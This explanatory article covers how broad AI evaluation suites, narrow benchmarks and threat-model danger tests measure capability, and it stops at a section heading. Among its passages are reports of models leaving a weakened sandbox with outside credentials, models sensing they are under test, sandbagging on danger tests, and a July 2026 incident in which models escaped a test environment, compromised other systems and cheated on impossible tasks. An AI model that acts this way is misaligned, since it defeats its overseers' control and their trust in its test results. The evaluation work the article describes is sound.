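# Broad capability evaluation suites for AI models: what they can and cannot tell about dangerous capability

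## What broad suites, narrow benchmarks and danger tests measure

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers evaluate AI models by giving them tasks and scoring the results. A broad suite combines tests of many kinds of task, such as mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, to estimate a model's general ability. A narrow benchmark tests one skill or subject and has its own score. A danger test examines whether a model could cause a specific severe harm or help someone cause it. Danger tests need a threat model, which states who could do what harm, by which steps, and with what help from the model.

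One recent model has results from all three kinds of test. The US developer Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026 under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with Fable open to everyone under strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos available only to organisations that apply. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports the model's score on a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives a score on a narrow benchmark. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the danger test from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports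 its tests of a new model.

| Instrument | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad suite, summed up in an index | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 62 for Fable 5.2 at its "xhigh" setting, level with its closest rivals | thezvi |
| Narrow benchmark | CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's own test on 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities | Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% | Help Net Security |
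| Danger test | Expert teams use Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria | No report to date above 3 out of 10 for feasibility; Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its second biology threshold | thezvi |

The score of 62 is useful for comparing models and for little else. It carries no information about software flaws or viruses, and it hides differences between skills. For example, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% on the AutomationBench benchmark, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. The 89.6% is easier to interpret, but finding a known flaw is only one step in a cyberattack.

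Of the three, the biology exercise comes closest to a real harm and is the hardest to interpret. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. These figures bear on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than without it. However, they are estimates and personal impressions, and a comparison with similar teams working unaided would be stronger evidence. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complained that outsiders could not tell what higher number would have changed it.

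### Models, agents and scaffolds

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) described a language model as a box that takes in text and generates text. On its own, the model can answer a question, but it cannot open a file or run a program. For that it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold might pass a command from the model to a computer, return the output to the model as new text, and repeat this until the task ends or the budget runs out. A model working inside a scaffold is called an agent.

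Evaluators have many scaffolds to choose from. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, names research designs such as ReAct and commercial coding products such as Claude Code and Codex. The choice can matter a great deal, because a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted to the provider, according to figures thezvi relayed from the benchmark's owners. Testing with the adapted scaffold cost about $4,100, compared with $24,200 for the standard one.

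### Measured and available capability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators reword the instructions (the prompt), add worked examples, supply better tools, allow more time, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected material. Liang and colleagues found that details of the prompt could change one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%.

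Developers also do not always know what their models can do. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) noted in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting the unchanged model to write out its reasoning could significantly improve its performance.

It is therefore necessary to separate measured capability, which is what the model achieved under the evaluator's set-up, from available capability, which is what a given user could achieve with their skill, money, time and access. Access alone can make a large difference, as it does with Fable and Mythos, which are the same model offered to different users. If a member of the public asks Fable to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, the request is blocked, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic then serves an answer from the older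 Opus 4.8. A verified security firm can put the same request to Mythos. Mythos scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery when Anthropic tested it, but a Fable user may get much less.

A test can also understate what a model can do in use. A determined user may build a better scaffold than the evaluator did or spend more on each attempt, and Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model might use other models released after the test as tools.

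Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, put the general problem in statistical form. They argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability rather than a direct measurement of it. The simplest theory of testing, borrowed from the testing of people, treats a score as true ability plus random error, so that errors cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson consider this unrealistic for AI models and propose adding further terms:

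φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed score on question i and θᵢ is the underlying ability on that question. The next three terms are shifts caused by the phrasing of the question (xᵢ), by settings such as how random the model's output is (h), and by context such as standing instructions (c). Only εᵢ is random, so running the same test many times reduces its effect but not the other shifts. An evaluator with a poor set-up can therefore get a very precise score that is well below what the model can do.

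Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, point out that a test can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A model that fails a dangerous task may have lacked the ability, the right prompt or enough time.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do when someone pushes it to its limits. Its tendency, or propensity, is what it does by default. For extreme risks, Shevlane and colleagues separated evaluations of dangerous capabilities from what they called alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm.

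A model's tendency to take dangerous actions can fall while its capability rises. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and most of the scenarios had no solution except escape. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Meanwhile, the models' ability to find software flaws rose, and a Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox. The fall is uncertain evidence about behaviour in the outside world, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did.

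This section concerns capability, because a model's good default behaviour offers limited reassurance if someone who intends harm can get round it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

A model's tendencies still matter when they distort the measurement of its capability. The main case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Grey and Segerie cite research in which language models selectively underperformed on tests of dangerous capability while maintaining their scores on general benchmarks. A high score on a broad suite and a low score on a danger test could therefore mean either that the model is less capable at the dangerous tasks or that it is hiding its ability.

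### From language tests to agent tasks

Researchers first tested language models on single datasets, such as the question-answering set SQuAD (2016), and then on small collections, such as SuperGLUE (2019). By 2022 they had built much larger collections. BIG-bench, published that year, gathered a wide range of tasks to measure general ability. According to its paper's subtitle, the aim was to extrapolate capabilities as well as quantify them. Other researchers soon took up extrapolation too. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), for example, used BIG-bench as its case study.

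Collecting tasks did not make models comparable, because developers tested their models on different ones. Liang and colleagues built their suite, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), around 16 core scenarios, each a combination of task, subject area and language. They found that developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of these scenarios, and that the original papers for Google's T5 and an Anthropic model had no test datasets in common. HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations with the same prompting method, which raised the average coverage to 96.0%. The team measured accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, and published a list of what the suite left out. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open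 ones.

HELM made models easier to compare, but it did not improve how their capabilities were elicited. Liang and colleagues deliberately used simple, generic prompts and acknowledged that more sophisticated ones would certainly produce stronger results. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), HELM ranked models by their average win rate over the 16 scenarios, meaning how often each model beat the others. A model's win rate can therefore change when new models are added to the comparison, even if the model itself has not changed.

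Danger tests became a distinct field in 2023. The proposal by Shevlane and colleagues, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, concerned harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
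- acquiring weapons
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test)
- self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running)

ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before the models' wider release, and OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could buy certain chemical compounds.

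Shevlane and colleagues left generally useful abilities, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, off their list of dangerous capabilities, though they granted that these could be relevant to danger. They also expected that a model's results on dangerous capabilities would often correlate with its overall capability. If they are right, a broad suite's score carries some information about danger, but the paper did not measure how much.

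Later suites moved from questions to longer tasks. METR's suite has over a hundred software tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR obtained a human baseline, which is the time or success rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. From these results it calculates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

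Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. In response, it built a capability index that gives each model a single number, fitted from the model's scores on many benchmarks, so that old and new models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and a model's score may shift slightly when new data are added.

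Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. This seriously limits the index as a guide to danger, because a model that excels only at attacking computer networks could look unremarkable on it. Epoch AI publishes a separate cyber index, which includes benchmarks that the general index does not use.

An evaluator who wants to draw a conclusion about danger from instruments like these has four questions to answer:

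1. Which tasks should the model attempt? Shevlane and colleagues conceded that even defining the average capability of leading models would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.
2. Which set-up should it have, including the scaffold, the prompts, the budget and the safeguards?
3. Which score should sum up the results, and how large is its error?
4. Which conclusion about a specific harm does that score support, and what result would have led to a different one?

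## Deciding what a broad suite is for

Which tasks belong in a suite depends on the decision the evaluator has to make. An evaluator has four main reasons to build a broad suite: to follow progress after single benchmarks saturate, to get a warning before models score measurably on hard tests of dangerous capability, to notice abilities that no threat model covers, and to decide which new models need expensive testing by experts. These reasons are not equally good, and the last holds only if narrower tests are also available.

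### Following progress after a benchmark saturates

Mathematics tests for AI have quickly become too easy. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on a set of school problems, compared with 60% for children aged nine to twelve. By 2023, OpenAI's best model could solve the same problems easily.

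In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished problems written with more than 60 mathematicians and meant to last longer. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them at first, but models trained to reason at length soon did much better, and in July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder level called Tier 4. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4's 50 problems. Each spent weeks on research and condensed the result into a problem whose answer a computer could check. The best model scored about 5% at launch, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

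GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% on Tier 4 in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September 2026, 14 months after Tier 4 launched, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Of the 43 that remain, 2 are public and do not count, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. The old version may have lowered scores, because an error in the answer key causes a correct solution to be marked wrong. However, this cannot explain the whole rise. At launch, all models together had solved only 3 problems. Even if they had also solved all 19 faulty ones, they would have reached 22 out of 50.

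Another reason for care is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that counted before the correction. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports somewhat reassuring results for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference was not statistically significant.

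Tier 4 was informative for only part of those 14 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain why with an S-shaped curve that relates a model's score on a benchmark to its capability:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

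Suppose α is 1 and the benchmark has 41 problems. If a model starts four units below the benchmark's difficulty and improves by one unit, it will solve about one more problem. The same improvement adds nine or ten problems if the model starts in the middle of the curve, where C equals D, but only about one if it starts three units above the benchmark's difficulty. Near either end of the curve, an evaluator cannot easily tell a real improvement from luck on a single problem.

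The Tier 4 results include scores near both ends of the scale. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini soon after the launch and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1. The test was too hard to show the differences in mathematical ability among the three models that scored 0%. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% according to 量子位 but 87.8% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and this 2.4-point gap is one problem.

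A broad suite gets round this by combining easy and hard tests. Ho and colleagues, whose method also underlies Epoch AI's capability index, fitted their curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The easy benchmarks distinguished weak models from one another, and the hard ones did the same for strong models. This is a good argument for breadth, but the approach depends on a steady supply of new tests at the right difficulty. In Epoch AI's next mathematics test, models try to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that mathematicians had not settled by August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. In a mathematics suite made up of Tier 4 and this test, Astra would be near the top of the curve for Tier 4 and near the bottom for the new one, with no test of intermediate difficulty. Ho and colleagues also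 warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them.

### Getting a warning before a danger test registers anything

A test of dangerous capability can also be too hard to distinguish between models. If it requires a complete attack on a well-defended network, every model may score zero for years, even as models get steadily closer to succeeding. Easier tests would show some of that progress.

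Some developers already use tests in this way. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls them leading indicators. Developers run quick benchmarks while a model is still in training, or measure its perplexity, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Some also split a hard task into component skills or give partial credit for unfinished work. The Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a benchmark gain will translate into real-world capability, so it treats a sharp break from the pattern of earlier models as a reason to investigate. An unexpectedly low score also calls for investigation, because it may result from a faulty set-up or sandbagging.

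Someone who watched only a general score would not have gotten this warning about GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's results, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tested whether the models could write working exploits for software flaws from the previous three months, Sol succeeded on 5.5% of the test and Astra on 39.0%.

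Easier cybersecurity tests would have been more useful as an early warning. Sol had already scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, which uses older flaws, while its score on new flaws was still near the bottom of the scale. The ExploitBench score may have been an early sign of what Astra could do, although OpenAI was concerned that exposure to historical vulnerabilities had affected results on the older tests. There is therefore a fairly strong case for using a series of increasingly difficult tests in one field as an early warning, and a much weaker case for using a single score averaged over many fields.

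### Noticing abilities that no threat model foresaw

People can only write tests for dangers they have already thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations miss risks from using AI in new domains and for novel tasks. A suite with many kinds of task tests a wider range of abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that tests of general knowledge can detect jumps in performance that specialised tests miss.

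To find such a jump, an evaluator has to look at the individual scores that make up the total. Ho and colleagues compared each model's score on a benchmark with the score their curve predicted from its general capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. They took this as weak evidence that developers had concentrated on different skills. An evaluator could use the same comparison to decide where to look more closely.

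However, the comparison works only for skills that the suite tests, and some of the most important surprises have come from elsewhere. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to a timeline that CSIS relays, there had been signs weeks earlier, when models in training received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage.

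A broad suite would have caught that behaviour only if its builders had thought to give many models impossible tasks on shared infrastructure. Catching unforeseen abilities is therefore the weakest argument for breadth. More kinds of task do improve the chance of noticing something, but developers also need to watch what models do in training and in use, and to give new types of ability separate attention. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that learns to operate a computer, which may call for expert assessment even if its scores on older benchmarks have fallen.

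### The case for narrow tests

General ability is not itself harmful. A model can become much better at mathematics, for example, without bringing anyone closer to a weapon. CSIS argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm.

A specific harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specific actor, such as a novice, an expert, a criminal organisation or a state, when that actor has enough resources and expertise to achieve it. How difficult the outcome is to achieve is separate from how bad it would be. Resources include money, materials, equipment and staff. Every actor starts with some resources and expertise, and an AI model may add to them by writing code or finding out why an experiment failed. The actor's distance to harm is what it still lacks.

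The same model can make a large difference to one actor and almost none to another. It might explain uranium enrichment to a member of the public, who would still have no centrifuges or uranium. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has much of the equipment and material, and might need only the technical help.

CSIS cites two biology studies in which models seem to have helped with writing but not detectably with laboratory work. In the first, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In the second, 153 people did practical laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a procedure with several stages. A general score could not have revealed this difference between writing and laboratory work. The second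 study is also dated, since it did not test the models of 2026.

CSIS recommends that a danger test should establish six things:

- the harmful outcome and the threshold for it
- the actor, and what that actor already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required
- the human work and physical constraints that remain
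- whether the same capability also helps defenders

The ladder is a metaphor, and CSIS gives no scale for measuring the distance. It is still a useful check on an evaluation, because an evaluator who cannot name the actor or the bottleneck has not yet tested for a particular danger.

A general score can also hide unusually strong ability in one field, as Epoch AI warns of its own index. OpenAI's figures contain an example. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, well ahead of Astra's 61.2. But on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, Astra scored 42.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. A regulator who used the general scores to rank the two models by cyberattack risk would have put them in the wrong order.

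Only a test based on a threat model can show which step toward harm has become easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes danger tests as proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act and help evaluators judge whether a model is close to a set threshold. If these tasks leave it unclear how much a model would help a particular kind of attacker, the paper recommends trials in which people attempt a difficult or dangerous task with the model's help.

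Narrow tests have their own weaknesses. The Google DeepMind paper acknowledges that the thresholds can be fairly abstract, so it is hard to tell when a model has reached one. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, states that existing tests are specific to one developer, cover one capability or produce separate results that nobody can combine into a single profile. A combined profile matters because several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action in a suitable workflow, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. An evaluator who tests each skill alone could judge every one safe and miss the danger of the combination.

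Saturation also affects danger tests, though differently. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. A perfect score may be enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but evaluators can no longer use the test to argue that a similar or stronger model is safe.

### Choosing which models need expert testing

Good tests for dangerous capabilities take time and skilled people, and no developer can run all of them on every model. The most practical use of a broad suite is to decide where to direct that effort. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three types of assessment, which differ in how much effort they take and what conclusions they can support.

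**Relative assessments** compare a new model with one that the developer has already evaluated. They take a few days and rely mostly on automated benchmarks, some general and some on subjects such as biology. They can support a claim of acceptable risk if the new model is less capable than one that was safe enough without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that was safe with particular safeguards and the developer will use those safeguards again.

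Neither argument is stronger than the evidence about the older model. The comparison also has to use the same prompting for both models and check that low scores do not come from refusals. If a model is far below any threshold of concern, even a large measurement error will not matter much. The Frontier Model Forum warns that closer to the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could be meaningful progress towards dangerous capability.

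Small gains can also add up. A developer might skip further testing of each new model because it is only slightly better than the last, and after five releases have a much more capable model that no expert has examined. The Forum reports that many developers set in advance an increase in performance, or a period of time, that triggers fuller testing. It would make sense to measure that increase from the last fully tested model rather than the last release.

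Some developers let models skip assessment if they were trained with little computation, but the Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for models with specialised capabilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. CSIS describes a case that supports this exception. In 2026, researchers used models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate bacteriophages, synthesised nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. The work needed expert researchers and extensive laboratory screening, so a novice could hardly have done it. But a suite of mathematics, programming and reading tasks would have revealed nothing about what those models could do.

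**Bottleneck assessments** test whether a model has a specific ability that experts believe actors need to cause severe harm but lack. For example, if novices who want to make a biological weapon usually fail at laboratory work, evaluators test whether the model can help them complete a laboratory procedure. They often compare the results with human experts' performance. Assessing a model near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results raise new questions.

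If the model clearly lacks the ability, the developer can argue that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had access to the model. That argument fails if the experts chose the wrong obstacle. It can also fail if an attacker combines two models, one good at generating ideas and another good at carrying them out.

**Threat simulation assessments** reproduce a large part of an attack from start to finish. Evaluators might have some novices attempt a safe imitation of the main steps with the model and others without it, then compare their success rates. This comparison measures uplift directly, so evaluators do not need to have identified the right bottleneck. It can also help a developer estimate the size of a risk and judge whether proposed safeguards are adequate.

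The Frontier Model Forum considers this kind of laboratory trial the most direct measure of risk widely available, but also says that it is extremely resource-intensive and may not be feasible for every model. A trial can understate the risk if it is too small to detect a real effect. It can also overstate the risk, because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to supply alone.

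In the simplest arrangement, a developer starts with a relative assessment, moves to a bottleneck assessment if the model is too capable for the first to clear it, and runs a threat simulation if no bottleneck remains. The Forum says developers often run several types at once. A broad suite belongs mainly at the start of this process, where it can help a developer decide that a weak model needs no further testing. The developer cannot use it to clear a model more capable than any it has tested before, or to establish that a model is dangerous.

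| Decision | Instrument needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are models improving in general? | Capability index fitted from many benchmarks | Some benchmarks must be hard enough that the best models still score in the middle of the range |
| Does a model in training need a closer look now? | Quick tests of increasing difficulty in each area of risk, scored separately | Nobody can reliably convert a gain on these tests into real-world capability |
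| Has a model gained an ability that nobody planned to test? | Broad suite, examined task by task, plus records of what models do in training and use | No suite covers every ability |
| Can a new model skip expert testing? | Relative assessment, using a broad suite and subject benchmarks | Suitable only for general-purpose models far below any threshold of concern |
| Does a model remove a known obstacle to a specific harm? | Bottleneck assessment with a human baseline | Experts may have chosen the wrong obstacle |
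| How much more could a given actor achieve with the model? | Threat simulation with a control group | High cost, and safe imitations in place of the real task |
| Are the proposed safeguards adequate? | Threat simulation that takes the safeguards into account | Converting the result into real-world risk still requires a lot of judgement |

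## Choosing the tasks and timing people on them

Changing the tasks in a suite can change the score as much as testing a new model does. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%. The suite is a useful example because METR has published its rules for choosing tasks, its conventions for timing people, and its results before and after the revision.

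Building a suite of this kind takes seven steps:

1. Define the population of tasks that the suite should represent.
2. Draft the tasks.
3. Ask a skilled person who did not write a task to try it.
4. Write a program that scores the result.
5. Time skilled people on the task.
6. Keep the answers private.
7. Include tasks that are too hard for today's models.

### Defining the population

The evaluator first has to decide what the tasks in a suite should represent. METR's *Desiderata*, an older guide for people writing tasks, aims for a fairly continuous measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in the world. It covers software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning, ways of improving a model after training, and general tasks of the kind a cybercriminal might need. METR preferred to measure general abilities rather than specific threats because if an agent could complete many kinds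 of expert projects lasting several days, it would be hard to declare it safe by ruling out threats one at a time.

The hope stated in the guide is that an agent that succeeds at most tasks will seem quite likely to pose a catastrophic risk, and that one that makes very little progress on any will seem very unlikely to. The second part is easier to defend, because an agent with broad ability may still lack what it needs to cause a particular harm.

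METR also wants an even spread of difficulty and a variety of obstacles. If every task depended on browsing the web, a small improvement in browsing could raise the whole score at once.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a single task. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

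*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's original suite of 170 tasks. The suite combined 97 tasks from HCAST, a varied set of mostly technical tasks, with 7 eight-hour machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench and 66 single-step tasks that take people less than a minute. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

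### Drafting, checking and protecting the tasks

Before anyone builds a task, METR's *Specification* recommends writing down what it tests, what the agent will have access to, the steps and hard parts, how long a person would need, and how to score the result. Many first ideas fail at this stage. The *Desiderata* guide gives examples of how to repair them:

| First idea | Problem | Better task |
|---|---|---|
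| Write an interpreter for Python | Models have probably trained on Python's own code | Write an interpreter for a new and obscure language |
| Get round the safeguards of ChatGPT | The developer can change the model at any time | Get round those of an open model running locally |
| Exploit a flaw in a live website | This is illegal and unethical | Find and fix a flaw in a website on the test machine |
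| Use digital forensics to answer a yes-or-no question | The agent can guess | Use digital forensics to find a random string of 10 characters |

A model may refuse a task that looks dangerous, and the evaluator then learns nothing about whether it could do the task. METR recommends finding a harmless task that needs the same skill. For example, an agent could retrain a model to stop refusing to discuss mathematics, rather than to stop refusing to help with crimes.

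New tasks often have missing files or loopholes. METR's *Quality Assurance* therefore calls for a skilled person to try each one with the same information and resources the agent will have. The tester logs progress about every half hour and stops the clock during breaks and while a long program runs. If a task is too long for a full trial, the tester can read the instructions, explore the files, describe an approach, work with hints, and estimate how long the whole task would take.

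These checks do not catch everything. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53 others. Among the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of human time, and 13 got both. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program, or an easy way for a model to score well without doing the work. Evaluators should expect to repair a suite long after its first use, and to re-run earlier models when they do.

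Private answers matter because a model that has seen a solution in training may be recalling it rather than solving the problem. Kwa and colleagues shared only a small subset of the HCAST tasks, and only on request. When METR tests an open model on private tasks, it uses a hosting company that retains none of the data. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the tasks are fair.

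### Scoring without a human judge

A program scores each of METR's tasks, and METR converts the score to a pass or fail. For HCAST tasks with a continuous score, a model passes if it reaches the target that METR gave the human participants. For RE-Bench, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, so the threshold may be higher than unaided people would have set.

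Automatic scoring makes it practical to run each task several times on each model. It also limits the kinds of task that can be included, because a program can rarely assess whether a piece of work shows good sense. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm.

In a METR note of January 2026, Thomas Kwa pointed out that developers can train models on any automatically gradable task, and that they do so extensively. A model may therefore be better at gradable work than at work in general, so its scores may also overstate its ability, even if it has never seen the tasks in the test.

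### Timing skilled people

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so the result depends on the conventions for timing them. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They had human attempts for 148 tasks and used researchers' estimates for another 21.

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own employees did the single-step tasks, in a web application that could accurately time tasks lasting a few seconds.

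These people were skilled but new to each problem, which can make them much slower. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's own software projects to both contractors and the people who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The success of AI agents on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

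A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An insider might do the same work much faster. When assessing danger, this means that a model with a long horizon could substantially help an outsider but save an experienced specialist far less time.

METR discards failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, in 4 and 6 hours, and three give up after 8. METR would rate the task at about 4.9 hours, the geometric mean of 4 and 6, even though most of the people who tried it could not do it in 8.

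Kwa and colleagues chose this rule for two reasons. Estimating how people's chance of success rises with time would have required many more attempts, and many failures seemed to have causes irrelevant to models. Some people lacked the right expertise, while others got bored or left early for a task where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues concede that the rule makes tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what models can do. The bias is greatest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. One alternative is survival analysis, which would treat a failure after 8 hours as evidence that the task takes more than 8 hours.

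The failures also make it hard to say when a model has overtaken people. If METR applied its method for models to its contractors, their horizon would be only about 1.5 hours, even though it paid them for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, considers what would happen if better-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks. The success curves of Claude Opus 4.5 and of people would then cross at a task length of only 35.9 minutes. The post treats this as a reason to collect better human baselines, although the same assumption delays its estimate of when models reach human level only from early to late 2026.

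**Why the geometric mean.** When several people complete a task, METR multiplies their times together and takes the nth root:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours on a task, the ordinary average is 3.7 hours and the geometric mean is 2.5, because the geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. The geometric mean suits these data because human times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. According to METR, using the ordinary average would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer.

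Together, these choices could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, though none of them is wrong. An evaluator comparing horizons from two organisations should first check that both organisations timed people the same way.

### What changed between versions 1.0 and 1.1

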